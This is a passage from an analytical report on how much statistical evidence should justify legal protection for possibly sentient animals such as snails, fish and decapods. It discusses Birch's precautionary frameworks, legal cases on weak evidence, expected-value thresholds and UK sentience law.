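Birch worried about this complaint in 2017, which is why he refused to relax the requirements for experiments and statistics. Rachael Brown does relax them, but she replies that this does not make anyone insensitive to evidence. Contrary results could indeed change the verdict. If four of the five snail teams had found evidence against pain, the snail would fall into her second pattern and lose its claim to precaution. By contrast, as Birch pointed out, research could hardly ever change the verdict of people who presume that every animal is sentient. The route to protection that Brown adds is even more responsive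 to evidence than Birch's one-indicator rule, under which an order with one established indicator still qualifies however many others researchers look for and fail to find.

She also replies that inference to the best explanation is common in science. That is true, but scientists also make bad inferences of this kind, so whether this one is good depends on how well the explanation compares with its rivals. When the rival is chance, a regulator can make the comparison by combining the p-values, as long as no studies are missing. Someone who accepts the combined result is applying the same standard for ruling out chance to the five studies together, not lowering it.

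The American Statistical Association's 2016 statement supports her. One of its six principles is that people should not base scientific conclusions or policy decisions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. Wasserstein and Lazar want them to also consider the study's design, the quality of its measurements and other evidence on the question. A regulator who dismisses the evidence on the snail because none of the five studies reached 0.05 ignores this advice. But another principle calls for full reporting, and a few encouraging results from an unknown number of attempts would not satisfy it.

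Statisticians have since disagreed about what to do with the threshold. In 2019, Wasserstein and two co-authors proposed dropping the phrase "statistically significant", and more than 800 researchers signed a similar appeal in *Nature*. John Ioannidis objected that without rules fixed in advance, researchers would find it easier to claim support for whatever they already believed. In 2021, a task force set up by the association's president defended the proper use of significance tests and added that thresholds are helpful when someone has to act.

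Legislators have to act, so the task force's view gives some support to Birch, who wanted a fixed limit because it is transparent. But none of these positions implies that a result just short of the limit is worthless. The statisticians disagree about how to make decisions with p-values, and someone on either side can accept that several such results carry information.

### Weak evidence in medicine and the courts

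Other fields routinely combine pieces of evidence that would each prove little alone. In 1965, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who had helped to link smoking to lung cancer, gave a lecture on how to decide whether something in the environment causes a disease. He listed nine things to consider, including the strength of the association, whether different researchers find it in different places, whether the exposure comes before the disease, whether larger doses do more harm, and whether a causal link is biologically plausible. He regarded none of the nine as conclusive or indispensable. He also said that no significance test could show whether an association was causal.

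Hill's method is closer to the lists of criteria for sentience than to Rachael Brown's inference. He assumed that researchers had already found a clear association that chance could not plausibly explain, and asked what did explain it. In this report's terms, detection was complete and he was combining evidence at the attribution step. The five snail studies are weak at the detection step, so Hill's example supports only part of what Brown needs.

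An American court case comes closer to the snail's situation. Matrixx Initiatives sold Zicam, a cold remedy applied inside the nose. Doctors told the company that some patients had lost their sense of smell after using it, and investors later sued because the company had not disclosed these reports. Matrixx argued that the reports could not matter to investors unless they were numerous enough to show a statistically significant risk. In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected this rule. Justice Sotomayor pointed out that doctors and regulators act on evidence of harm that is not statistically significant, so reasonable investors might care about it too. The Court considered the reports' source and content, and noted that earlier research had linked zinc, the active ingredient, to loss of smell. It did not hold that every report of harm matters to investors.

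In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the same court had allowed a judge to exclude a set of weak studies. Robert Joiner, an electrician who had smoked, blamed his lung cancer on PCBs, chemicals in the equipment he worked on. His experts relied on experiments in which infant mice developed tumours after massive doses, and on four studies of people. The researchers in one study were unwilling to blame PCBs for the extra deaths they found. Another found an increase in deaths that was not statistically significant. A third did not mention PCBs, and the people in the fourth had also swallowed toxic rice oil. The Court held that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data.

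Justice Stevens, who dissented in part, objected to judging the studies one at a time. He wrote that it is "not intrinsically 'unscientific'" for experienced professionals to weigh all the available evidence together, and noted that US environmental regulators do the same. Rachael Brown gives her critics a very similar reply.

The two rulings are compatible because the Court was answering different questions. The investors wanted to know about a possible harm, while Joiner had to prove the cause of his cancer. A larger sample might have fixed his study with the non-significant result, but not the ones that measured something else or failed to rule out another cause. Pooling the snail studies could likewise make up for small samples, but not for these other defects.

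The analogy between drugs and sentience fails in one important respect, because researchers can later check whether a warning about a drug was right. People who lose their sense of smell usually notice, and a doctor can test them. If enough people use the product, researchers can compare them with people who do not. Over the years, regulators can learn how often early warnings are right and adjust how seriously they take new ones. A larger study can confirm that snails avoid a chamber, but no later study will directly reveal whether they avoid it because of a feeling. A regulator who protects snails on weak evidence may never find out whether the decision was right.

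### Indicators without an independent check

This is the basis of the most serious complaint. In 1913, the behaviourist John B. Watson wrote that one could assume consciousness was present or absent anywhere without affecting the problems of behaviour. *Why is animal consciousness controversial?* (Birch, 2025) gives a modern version of the argument to a character called Skepticus, who debates the trusting Credulus and the moderate Moderus.

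Skepticus accepts that in everyday life, people can explain odd footprints in the snow by supposing that someone with odd shoes walked past. But he thinks science needs a stricter standard, which he takes from the nineteenth-century astronomer John Herschel. Under this standard, scientists may explain something by a cause only if they have independent evidence that the cause exists and can produce effects of that kind. Darwin met it by using selective breeding to show that selection occurs and can produce large changes before he used selection to explain the origin of species. Nobody has provided this kind of independent evidence for pain in snails.

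Moderus replies that each person has the required evidence at first hand. He went back to a museum this year because he enjoyed his visit last year, so feelings exist and can affect behaviour. Skepticus would rule out such evidence, treating people's reports of their feelings as behaviour to be explained rather than as accurate descriptions of experience. Few people would want medicine to follow this rule strictly, because a painkiller trial could then show only that patients say different things after taking the drug, not that it relieves their pain.

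First-hand evidence tells us much more about humans than about snails. It shows that a feeling can bring someone back to a museum, but it doesn't show that every animal that returns to a good place or avoids a bad one does so because of a feeling. Skepticus mentions a patient who said he was completely blind after a brain injury, but who could walk down a long corridor and avoid the obstacles in it. Moderus has a good answer for dogs and small children. If adults play because they enjoy it, there is no reason to suppose that a child plays because of some unfelt substitute. This answer is weaker for snails. Their ancestors and ours separated more than 500 million years ago, so it would be less surprising if similar behaviour had different causes.

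Another reply is that researchers can calibrate several tests against one another even if none of them is known to be right. Doctors may have three imperfect tests for an infection and no certain way to tell who has it. If they give all three to a large group of people, there are eight possible combinations of results. The frequencies of any seven determine the eighth, so the data supply seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, which are the share of people infected and, for each test, the rates at which it detects infected people and wrongly flags healthy ones. If the tests make their errors independently, statisticians can estimate all seven from the pattern of agreement.

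In principle, researchers could use this method with three indicators in a large number of species to estimate how often non-sentient species show each indicator, which nobody can count directly. But the estimates would be wrong if a single unfelt mechanism made several indicators occur together. The method also sorts species into two groups without revealing what distinguishes them. The groups might differ in whether they are sentient, or only in whether their brains combine information about harm with other information. Doctors can often resolve the same ambiguity by finding the microbe that causes a disease, but agreement between indicators of sentience can show that they track the same thing without showing that it is a feeling.

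Dawkins avoids the problem by leaving consciousness out of the definition of animal welfare. In her view, an animal with good welfare is healthy and "has what it wants". In *Should animal welfare be defined in terms of consciousness?*, Birch (2022) accepts that this makes indicators of welfare easier to validate, but thinks definitions involving consciousness better capture why welfare matters. Dawkins's definition also does not help lawmakers decide which animals to cover, because an oyster can be healthy or sick whether or not it feels anything.

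In 2026, the journal *Animal Sentience* published several commentaries on *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch's book about decisions that affect beings whose sentience is uncertain. In *On the edge of science?*, Briffa and Sneddon (2026) discuss how to define sentience and how researchers can investigate it. They think conceptual problems remain unresolved, but the book makes a compelling case for continuing the research. This is reasonable, but the behaviourist argues that more research of the same kind will not provide the missing check.

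Tests that contrast felt and unfelt processing have a better chance of doing so. Browning and Birch (2022), in *Animal sentience*, suggest such tests for perception, especially vision, and call for better tests of this kind for feelings, which matter more for the snail.

For now, the lack of an independent check is a good reason for caution about every claim of sentience in animals distantly related to humans. This applies to claims based on Birch's single significant indicator as much as to those based on weak evidence. The lack of a check doesn't support the belief that snails feel nothing, since nobody can independently check that belief either. Even Skepticus accepts that people may err on the side of caution when they set welfare policy.

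### Selection and interpretation by advocates

Browman and Skiftesvik describe four overlapping biases in research on aquatic animals: ignoring or under-reporting negative results, interpreting findings according to faith, claiming the authority of science for more than it covers, and HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known"). HARKing means finding an explanation that fits the results and presenting it as if it had been the original prediction.

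HARKing could produce Rachael Brown's first pattern from random behaviour. Suppose five teams test snails that behave at random, and each team states beforehand which change in behaviour would suggest pain. Ignoring ties, all five results will lean that way only once in 32 attempts on average. If the teams decide afterwards, they can call an active snail agitated and a still one subdued, and the results will lean towards pain every time.

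A dispute about zebrafish larvae shows how this could happen. In 2017, Lopez-Luna and colleagues reported that larvae moved less after exposure to acid, and that aspirin, morphine and the anaesthetic lidocaine prevented the change. Diggles and several co-authors criticised the study that year, partly because another laboratory had found that acid made larvae move more. If researchers can count either change as a sign of pain, almost any result will count as evidence of pain.

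In *Fish sentience denial*, Sneddon, Lopez-Luna and colleagues (2018) replied that the two laboratories had used different doses. The other laboratory's main experiment used acetic acid at up to 0.025 per cent, while Lopez-Luna and colleagues found that it took at least 0.1 per cent to reduce activity. At 0.01 per cent, larvae in both laboratories moved more. This is a good answer to the charge of contradiction. Other researchers can also preregister the prediction that weak acid will make larvae more active and stronger acid will make them less active.

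The reply also identifies mistakes by the critics. They cited a study of adult fish as showing increased activity, but it measured only how often the fish stayed near the surface. They did not mention an experiment in which heat produced the same results as acid. They also objected that the painkiller doses were high, although one of the critics had used comparable doses of morphine in his own work on fish.

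None of this shows that the larvae feel pain. Morphine had made shore crabs sluggish, but it kept the larvae moving, so sedation cannot explain the result. But a drug that stops acid from stimulating the nerves would keep larvae moving even if they felt nothing. Sneddon and colleagues want further studies of whether larvae of this age meet all the criteria for animal pain.

Browman and Skiftesvik later joined Diggles in the 2024 paper, which gives ten reasons for scepticism about fish and aquatic invertebrates. They appeal to what the sociologist Robert Merton called organised scepticism, which means examining every claim critically, whoever makes it. They write that they support animal welfare but want laws to rely on validated, measurable indicators. Elwood's laboratory answered one of the specific objections from Diggles and colleagues by publishing its old experiment on prawns' eyestalks.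 Registering studies in advance would answer their general complaint about selection better than any reply about a particular experiment.

The same scepticism should apply to sceptics, as the overlooked heat experiment shows. Birch notes that some sceptics about fish sentience depend financially on the aquaculture industry. But he warns against assuming that scepticism is always self-interested, since many sceptics have nothing to gain from it. An author's interests or sympathies are a good reason to check the work carefully, but they do not show that it is wrong.

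### Moral stakes and standards of evidence

In 1953, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgements when they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should want stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

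The test of ten snails shows how this affects the choice of threshold. If a team requires nine snails to avoid the chamber, a species that chooses at random will pass about 1 per cent of the time, but a species in which 70 per cent of snails would avoid the chamber will fail 85 per cent of the time. If the team requires only seven, the first species will pass 17 per cent of the time and the second will fail 35 per cent of the time. The stricter requirement makes sense if a false claim is much worse than a missed effect, as it may be for scientists who plan to build on the result. A lawmaker who is worried about hurting millions of snails might reasonably prefer the looser requirement.

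The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable each one is and leave the decision to others. Seth and Dienes's proposal to report Bayes factors would work in much the same way. Birch, who advises governments, likewise says in LSE's *Expert Voices* (2026) that his reports are "full of language that conveys uncertainty and varying degrees of confidence".

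Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that this cannot remove value judgements entirely, because researchers also risk error at earlier stages. In one of her examples, from research on the chemical dioxin, experts examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about how many showed tumours. However they classified a borderline slide, they made one kind of mistake more likely. A researcher faces the same problem when a snail stops halfway into the chamber, and so does a panel choosing between medium and high confidence for a criterion. In Douglas's view, values can help to decide how much evidence is enough, but they cannot replace evidence, so researchers may not count a result as favourable because they want it to be.

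This distinction largely answers the fourth complaint. As in Seth and Dienes's example of fish, higher stakes can justify acting on weaker evidence without changing anyone's assessment of how strong that evidence is.

Dawkins's argument for keeping science and politics apart is compatible with this. In a 2022 commentary, she argued that the separation makes clear that people can accept a lower standard of evidence for ethical and political decisions than for rigorous science, and that it helps researchers avoid giving too much weight to results that suit their politics. She has also argued that animals are best served when researchers admit what they do not know. Her position is therefore less opposed to Rachael Brown's than it sounds. Dawkins could accept precautions for the snail on the basis of five weak studies, provided nobody claimed they had scientifically established that snails feel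 pain.

Birch disagrees with her about standards. In a reply that year, he argued that the science of sentience, like any other empirical science, provides evidence without certainty, and that this evidence helps people make better decisions. He thinks the quality of the evidence should be high in every context, including public policy. This need not count against Rachael Brown's view, because evidence can be of high quality and still be weak. A careful, registered study of ten snails can be as well designed as a study of a thousand. Birch's demand for quality gives him a reason to exclude most anecdotes, but not five sound studies that are merely small.

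Crump (2022), in *Animal sentience science and policy*, agrees with Birch that researchers can advise lawmakers without losing their scientific integrity. He notes that sentience researchers contributed to the UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022 but not to the US Animal Welfare Act of 1966, and he thinks the British law defines sentient animals much more plausibly. This is some evidence that scientific advice improves laws, though British lawmakers also had another 56 years of research to draw on. It does not address Dawkins's worry that politics could bias the research. Registering studies in advance would do more to prevent that bias than asking researchers to stay out of public debate.

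Sceptics also let the stakes influence how much evidence they require. Diggles and colleagues defend a high standard of evidence partly by citing the unintended consequences of welfare laws and the importance of global food security. According to Sneddon and colleagues, the neuroscientist Brian Key wanted to abandon the precautionary principle for fish because it would cost industry too much. These may be good reasons to require more evidence before passing a law, but they are not reasons to think that fish feel less. Someone who relies on them cannot consistently object when others accept weaker evidence because a mistake might cause suffering.

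In his 2025 dialogue, Birch also applies inductive risk to science itself. Moderus borrows William James's idea that people must balance the risk of believing falsehoods against the risk of missing important truths. He thinks scientists worry too much about the first risk when they refuse to admit first-hand evidence of consciousness, even as a tentative starting point. Skepticus replies that admitting it deliberately loosens a long-standing rule, and Moderus does not deny this. The complaint about lower standards therefore has some force here. But the change concerns how anyone infers feelings from behaviour, so it is needed for strong indicators as well as weak ones.

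Some writers would act on much less evidence than Rachael Brown requires, or on none at all. Marc Bekoff, in another 2022 commentary, writes that people already have enough data to know that many other animals are sentient, and that it is not anti-science to want more action for them now. His position is strong for monkeys and dogs, but it does not help a regulator decide about the snail. In 2017, Leslie Irvine argued that even presuming all animals sentient need not be unscientific. That presumption would end most research on animals, but she regards their use as a custom that science could give up. She thinks that science as an institution is heavily invested in the status quo.

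Irvine has a point about the practical objection to a universal presumption. Rules that protect human subjects also make some experiments impossible, and that alone doesn't make them unscientific. Birch's other objection, that evidence would hardly matter under such a presumption, is more serious. A society could still adopt the presumption on moral grounds without making any scientific error. But it would then be protecting animals regardless of the evidence, and Rachael Brown wants the evidence to be the reason for protecting them.

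*The Edge of Sentience* divides the work between experts, who assess and communicate the evidence, and the public, who decide which precautions would be proportionate. In *Sentience and society*, Wandrey and Halina object that this division takes too little account of the moral and social values already present in the experts' work, a concern much like Douglas's. Other commentators have asked which values should guide the decision. John Adenitire (2026) thinks Birch may end up with only a minimal standard of protection because he looks for policies that people with very different ethical views can all accept. Tomasz Żuradzki (2026) would like a fuller justification of the priority Birch gives to avoiding under-attribution, the mistake of treating a sentient being as if it felt nothing, and thinks this priority should vary from one domain to another. More experiments on snails could not provide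 that justification, because they cannot show how much worse it is to overlook a sentient animal than to protect one that feels nothing.

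## How much evidence for how much protection

If lawmakers have judged how much worse it is to overlook a sentient animal than to protect one that feels nothing, they can work out how probable sentience has to be for a particular measure to be worthwhile.

### Cost divided by harm

A measure costs the same whether or not the animals are sentient, but it averts harm only if they are. If p is the probability of sentience, H the harm averted and C the cost, the expected benefit is p × H. The measure is worth taking when this exceeds C, so the condition is

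p > C ÷ H

Suppose that people collect the sea snail for food, and that lawmakers count the suffering this would cause as 50 units of harm if the snails are sentient. A code of practice for handling the snails costs 1 unit, and a ban on collecting them costs 20. If either measure would prevent all the harm, the code is worth its cost when the probability of sentience is at least 2 per cent, and the ban when it is at least 40 per cent. The table applies these thresholds to the earlier probabilities, all of which started from 5 per cent.

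| Evidence about the snail | Probability of sentience | Expected harm averted | Code (cost 1) | Ban (cost 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five weak lines, independent | 63% | 31.5 | Worth it | Worth it |
| One strong line | 34% | 17 | Worth it | Not worth it |
| Five weak lines that may share a cause | 14% | 7 | Worth it | Not worth it |
| None | 5% | 2.5 | Worth it | Not worth it |

The code passes in every case, but the ban passes only if the five weak lines of evidence are independent. A regulator who cannot tell whether they are can therefore adopt the code with confidence, but not the ban.

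The last row shows that the code is worth its cost before anyone has tested a snail, so the five studies don't affect the decision. They would matter to someone who started from a probability of 1 per cent. The code would not be worth its cost at that probability, but any of the three kinds of evidence would raise it enough to justify the code, to 24, 9 and 3 per cent respectively.

The comparison also changes if lawmakers can choose between the measures. Suppose the code would avert 30 of the 50 units and the ban would avert all 50. Replacing the code with the ban would then cost 19 more units and avert 20 more, which is worthwhile only if the probability of sentience is above 95 per cent. A cheap, effective measure can therefore make a costly one hard to justify, even for an animal that is probably sentient.

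### Expected welfare

Birch has proposed a similar rule for scientists who advise on animal welfare policy. Birch (2017), in *Animal Cognition and Human Values*, which a journal published the following year, considers an adviser who must decide whether to affirm that a species has a mental state such as pain. The adviser should do so when

odds that the species has the state > welfare lost by wrongly affirming it ÷ welfare lost by wrongly not affirming it

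With the snail's figures, this gives the same thresholds as before. A mistaken ban loses 20 units, and a mistaken failure to ban loses 30, because it allows 50 units of harm but avoids the 20 that a ban would lose. Odds of 20 to 30 correspond to a probability of 40 per cent.

However, Birch counts only the welfare of non-human animals. He reasons that policymakers and industry representatives already speak for humans, so an adviser who also allowed for human interests would count them twice. Oddly, this means that if a mistaken ban would harm only humans, the right-hand side is zero, and the adviser should affirm that snails feel pain on any probability above zero. Birch does not discuss this consequence, and his own recommendation for pain is more moderate because it requires credible scientific evidence. The threshold may also be above zero in practice, because a mistaken attribution can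 harm other animals. For example, rules protecting crabs in laboratories might lead researchers to use more vertebrates.

Birch gives an example in which mistakenly attributing a feeling to animals could harm the animals it is meant to help. In a 2004 study, Kristin Hagen and Donald Broom trained cows to press a button that opened a gate to food. The cows' heart rates rose when they learned the task or got faster at it, which might mean they enjoyed learning. If so, farmers could relieve boredom by giving cows puzzles. But the cows might have been frustrated, and animals that cannot solve the puzzles could suffer needless stress. Although the main result had a p-value of 0.009, Birch thinks advisers should want more evidence before recommending such puzzles.

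His two examples show that statistical significance is a poor guide to how much evidence a policy needs. For pain, he would act on evidence that is inconclusive and still disputed, because overlooking pain is much worse than wrongly attributing it. For puzzles, a clearly significant result is not enough, because a mistake in either direction can hurt the cows.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng applied the same reasoning to the precautionary principle in his commentary on Birch's 2017 proposal. According to Birch's summary, Ng argues that treating a sentient animal as non-sentient is far worse than the reverse mistake, so maximising expected welfare means protecting an animal once its probability of sentience passes a very low threshold. On this view, the one-indicator rule is a rule of thumb for telling when the probability is high enough.

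This interpretation supports Rachael Brown's position more than Birch's. If the aim is to detect a probability of sentience above some threshold, it should not matter whether that probability comes from one strong line of evidence or five weak ones. On the earlier figures, the one-indicator rule can exclude a snail that is more likely to be sentient than one it admits. A rule of thumb may make some such mistakes, but they are a reason to improve it where better information is available.

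### Crab suffering and human benefit

Birch was sympathetic to Ng's argument but preferred a fixed bar. He wanted a principle that people could accept whether they think in terms of total welfare or of duties to animals. He also doubted that anyone could do the calculation. Protecting decapods might raise food prices, eliminate jobs and create paperwork that reduces research. He asked what "common currency" anyone could use to compare these losses with the suffering of crabs, and how much a human would have to benefit to offset one crab's suffering. Arguments about such questions could delay protection indefinitely. Under a fixed bar, lawmakers act once the evidence is sufficient, without having to settle these questions first.

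The 50 units in the snail example hide this problem. But lawmakers often need only a rough comparison. At a probability of 14 per cent, a measure is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent is at least about seven times its cost, and at 63 per cent, about 1.6 times. People who disagree about the exact value of a snail's suffering may still agree that it is more than seven times the cost of a code of practice.

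A fixed standard of evidence still requires weighing the benefits of protection against its burdens. Birch writes that he considers protecting decapods worth the burdens, and calls this a qualitative judgement. Anyone who adopts his rule makes a similar judgement about every order of animals that might meet it. Judging them all together saves time, but the same evidence then triggers protection whether the likely harm is large or small.

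A stronger reason to require a minimum standard of evidence is that the expected-value rule sets none. If an animal is so numerous that a measure costing 20 units might avert 5 million units of harm, a 0.0004 per cent probability of sentience is enough to justify the measure. Nobody can say whether the probability for a dust mite is above or below that. Lawmakers who followed the rule at such low probabilities would be guessing, and a slightly different guess could justify the opposite policy.

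### Matching the response to the evidence

Lawmakers can also avoid an all-or-nothing choice by varying the response, as Browning suggested for anecdotal evidence. The philosopher Daniel Steel requires precautions to be proportionate, meaning consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the principle used to justify it does not also prohibit it, and efficient if it reduces the threat effectively and minimizes harmful side effects.

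Funding research before protecting an animal is another graded response, and Birch's amended rules allow it in borderline cases. The expected-value rule can show when this makes sense. Suppose researchers could run one of the tests that contrast felt and unfelt processing. As before, half of sentient species and one in twenty non-sentient species would pass.

If the snail's initial probability of sentience is 34 per cent, a ban is not yet worthwhile. The snail has about a 20 per cent chance of passing the test, which would raise that probability to 84 per cent and give the ban an expected net benefit of about 22 units. The test therefore has an expected benefit of roughly 4.4 units, and lawmakers should be willing to give up to that much for it, or less if snails would suffer during the wait.

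The same test would not change the decision on the code of practice, because failing it would lower the snail's probability of sentience to 21 per cent, still far above the 2 per cent that the code requires. The test would not change the decision on the ban either if the snail's probability started at 63 per cent, because a failure would leave it at 47 per cent. Research should therefore come before protection only when its result could change the decision. For cheap measures it often can't, and waiting for it allows avoidable harm.

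### Sentience candidates and investigation priorities

In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) replaced the one-indicator rule with a framework that separates assessing the evidence from choosing protective measures. An animal, or any other system, is a sentience candidate if the evidence both implies "a realistic possibility of sentience" that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify welfare risks and to design and assess precautions.

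To decide which possibilities are realistic, Birch looks at which theories of sentience have enough evidence to matter in practical decisions. These range from theories on which sentience requires brain mechanisms found only in primates to theories on which a midbrain, or an invertebrate brain structure that does a similar job, is enough. He wants policymakers to take the whole range seriously. He excludes theories on which sentience requires language, and theories on which a spinal cord or living tissue without a brain is enough.

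Some animals don't qualify as candidates because hardly anyone has studied them. Birch calls an animal an investigation priority if further research could plausibly make it a candidate and if people affect it in ways that might then call for precautions. He doesn't yet count these animals as candidates, because without evidence about what harms them, people can only guess which precautions would help. He does propose, however, that companies should need a licence to farm any candidate or investigation priority that welfare rules don't yet cover. To get one, a company would have to sign up to a code of good practice and, where necessary, fund the research needed to write it.

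Birch's list of candidates includes all adult vertebrates, octopuses, squid, cuttlefish, adult insects, and crabs, lobsters and most other decapods. His investigation priorities include spiders, insect larvae, nematode worms and gastropods, the class that contains snails. Even without evidence specific to its species, a sea snail would therefore already be a research priority, and anyone wanting to farm it would need a licence. The five studies would matter if they were enough to make the snail a candidate.

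### How a panel would choose the measures

Under Birch's framework, decision-makers who put a sentience candidate at risk of suffering must consider which precautions would be proportionate, and ignoring the question is reckless or negligent. They may still conclude that no available measure is proportionate, so a candidate does not automatically get legal protection. After experts identify the candidates, a citizens' panel of at least 150 randomly selected people would debate the measures.

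The panel would start from a published shortlist of feasible options, to which interested groups could force additions. It would then put each option through four tests:

- *Permissibility in principle.* The option must be compatible with human rights law and must not depart too far from the public's shared values.
- *Adequacy.* It must reduce the risk to an acceptable level or, if no permissible option can, reduce it as far as any of them would.
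- *Reasonable necessity.* It must not impose costs or harms beyond what adequacy reasonably requires.
- *Consistency.* The panel must be able to reconcile it with how society treats comparable risks, including any new risks it creates.

Experts would estimate how much each option reduces the risk and state their confidence in plain language. The citizens would decide how much reduction is enough. For the snail, they might consider the code of practice adequate because the evidence of sentience is thin, and the ban would then fail the test of reasonable necessity. If the code still allowed people to boil snails alive, the citizens might find it inadequate and look for something stronger.

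This resembles the expected-value comparison between the code and the ban, but it doesn't require a common unit. The panel may look at a cost-benefit analysis, although Birch does not want it to settle a conflict of values. The tests leave so much to the panel that two panels with the same evidence could set different levels of acceptable risk, and the procedure would not show which was mistaken. Birch accepts this disadvantage because he thinks a democratic society should settle conflicts of values democratically.

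### "Realistic possibility" and weak evidence

Neither of the two conditions for candidature mentions statistical significance. In 2017, Birch rejected Rachael Brown's proposal because admitting weak evidence would leave lawmakers without an objective and transparent standard. By 2024, he was writing that deciding how much evidence is substantial enough calls for "case-specific criteria and expert judgement". He had therefore given up the precision that had been his main reason for excluding the snail she discussed.

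Birch also describes evidence in a way that suits her argument, comparing criteria for sentience to the symptoms of a disease. No single symptom is conclusive, but each additional one makes the disease more likely. This reasoning works even when the symptoms themselves are uncertain, since a doctor who is only fairly sure that a patient has a rash still takes it into account.

Birch also does not require sentience to be likely. UK government analysts use a scale on which a "realistic possibility" starts at 40 per cent, and he considers that minimum unwarranted. He also objects to describing a 5 per cent probability as a remote chance, as the scale does. He gives no figure of his own, but judging by these objections, a 14 or 34 per cent probability that a snail is sentient is not obviously too low to count.

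His example of *Stentor*, the single-celled organism, is also a much weaker argument against Rachael Brown. In 2017, the requirement for a significant result kept it out of the law. In 2024, single-celled organisms are not candidates because every theory in the realistic range holds that sentience requires something that works like a brain. A regulator can therefore accept weak evidence about snails without having to do the same for *Stentor*.

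But the concession is only partial. Birch requires "a substantial base of positive evidence", and someone could reasonably deny that five studies of ten animals each provide one. He wants a low bar for starting a discussion about precautions, but he also says that weak evidence cannot justify "radical policy responses" and that experts should tell the public when the evidence is thin. His definition leaves experts to decide whether several non-significant results that point the same way qualify, and they would have to ask whether the studies are independent and whether any are missing.

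The consequences of passing the test have also changed. Under the 2017 rule, evidence that met the bar brought a whole order of animals within the law, whereas in 2024 it starts a debate that may end in a modest measure or in none. A false positive therefore does less harm at this stage, which strengthens the case for admitting weak evidence.

### Precautions that create other risks

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle contradicts itself because every precaution creates new risks, so the principle both requires and forbids it. The philosopher Colin Klein applied this argument to decapods in his commentary on Birch. The principle would forbid research on decapods because they might be sentient, but would also require that research because it might help to cure cancer.

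Birch replied that no single precautionary principle covers every decision. His own concerned only the risks of overlooking sentience. It required lawmakers to include decapods in welfare law but did not require them to ban research on decapods, and it could never require anyone to do that research. He thought a real conflict would arise only if protecting animals created a credible risk of an environmental or public health catastrophe, and he did not think it did.

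This answers Klein's example but not the general objection, because a different precaution could put people at serious risk. Birch's later test of consistency deals with such cases more directly. His example is school closures during the COVID-19 pandemic, which slowed the virus but put children at risk of neglect, isolation and lost learning. When both acting and not acting are dangerous, he recommends looking for a response that is proportionate to both risks. If there is none, the precautionary principle no longer provides the answer, and people have to judge which risk is worse.

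The expected-value rule avoids this contradiction because it counts the risks on both sides in one calculation. Suppose the code of practice had a one in a thousand chance of preventing a medical discovery worth 5,000 units. The expected loss from adopting it would rise from 1 unit to 6, and the required probability of sentience from 2 to 12 per cent. If the snail's probability of sentience was 14 per cent, the code would still narrowly pass. Instead of giving up on precaution because of Klein's mere possibility of a cure, we should therefore estimate how likely the cure is.

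Insects are the hardest case for anyone worried about false positives. Biologists use fruit flies in an enormous number of experiments, and regulating all of them could slow a great deal of research to protect animals that may feel nothing. Birch's 2017 warning about this led Adamo and Mallatt to think he was denying that fruit flies are sentient. He replied that he wasn't, and that if the evidence supported bringing insects into the law, we would have to accept the consequences for research. He asked only for streamlined approval procedures and careful attention to cost-effectiveness.

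That reply is consistent with his 2017 rules, under which cost is not a reason to exclude an animal from legal protection. The expected-value rule supports a more selective approach. A requirement to kill surplus flies quickly might cost almost nothing, while a full ethical review of every experiment might cost a lot and prevent little suffering. *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* gives another reason to link indicators to specific precautions for insects: people often find insects disgusting and may have economic reasons not to recognise their sentience.

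### Presuming that all animals are sentient

Others would protect animals before there is any evidence. Leadbeater, for example, would presume that every animal is sentient. Birch argued against this presumption, pointing also to the European Union's Lisbon Treaty, which describes animals as sentient beings and requires governments to pay full regard to their welfare, but does not specify which animals. In practice, lawmakers still decide case by case which ones each rule covers.

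Jones (2017), in *The precautionary principle*, considered an even stronger rule, that people must treat every member of a species as sentient whenever there is any uncertainty. He rejected it because it would apply to practically every living thing. But he pointed out that scientists and philosophers have often presumed the opposite, that an animal lacks sentience until someone rigorously proves otherwise. He called this a "decautionary" principle and considered it just as unreasonable. In his view, science alone cannot justify putting the burden of proof on those who believe an animal is sentient.

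In 2024, the philosopher Kristin Andrews argued that researchers should adopt the working assumption that all animals are conscious. She argued that scientists cannot work out which animals are conscious by counting indicators, because that requires a secure theory of consciousness, which they don't yet have. She thinks they are more likely to develop one if they start from this assumption and study very simple animals, such as the roundworm *C. elegans*. Researchers can do this without claiming to have shown that worms feel pain, so the assumption does not imply that the law should protect worms.

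As a legal rule, a universal presumption treats the cheap measure for the snail, the code of practice, the same as the costly one, the ban. Leadbeater's conclusion that evidence is unnecessary is right for the code of practice if the starting probability is 5 per cent, but not for the ban, which needs a probability of 40 per cent. The presumption could also weaken protection. Birch worried that if people came to regard bacteria as sentient, they might ask why they should care about commercial fishing when their own immune systems kill billions of sentient beings every day.

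### Decapods in UK law

The UK had acted on thin evidence about an invertebrate before. In 1992, a government advisory committee found insufficient evidence to suggest "with any certainty" that cephalopods could feel pain, but it gave the common octopus the benefit of the doubt, citing its large and complex nervous system and its behaviour. Birch thinks later research vindicated this decision, although he considers brain size a poor reason for it. One favourable case doesn't show how often such decisions turn out well.

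Decapods had a chance to gain legal protection when the UK left the European Union and ministers declined to copy the Lisbon Treaty's clause on sentience into British law. After animal welfare organisations campaigned, the government introduced its own bill, whose first draft covered only vertebrates. Under pressure to include some invertebrates, the environment department commissioned the 2021 review by Birch and his colleagues. Parliament followed the review's advice and included cephalopods and decapods in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022.

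The Act requires ministers to give "all due regard" to the welfare of sentient animals when making policy, and it created a committee to monitor whether they do. This is a fairly light requirement, so it needs less evidence than a ban would. The Act covers even the little-studied penaeid shrimps. Birch's 2024 book classes the suborder containing these shrimps as an investigation priority rather than a sentience candidate, so the law now goes further than his framework requires.

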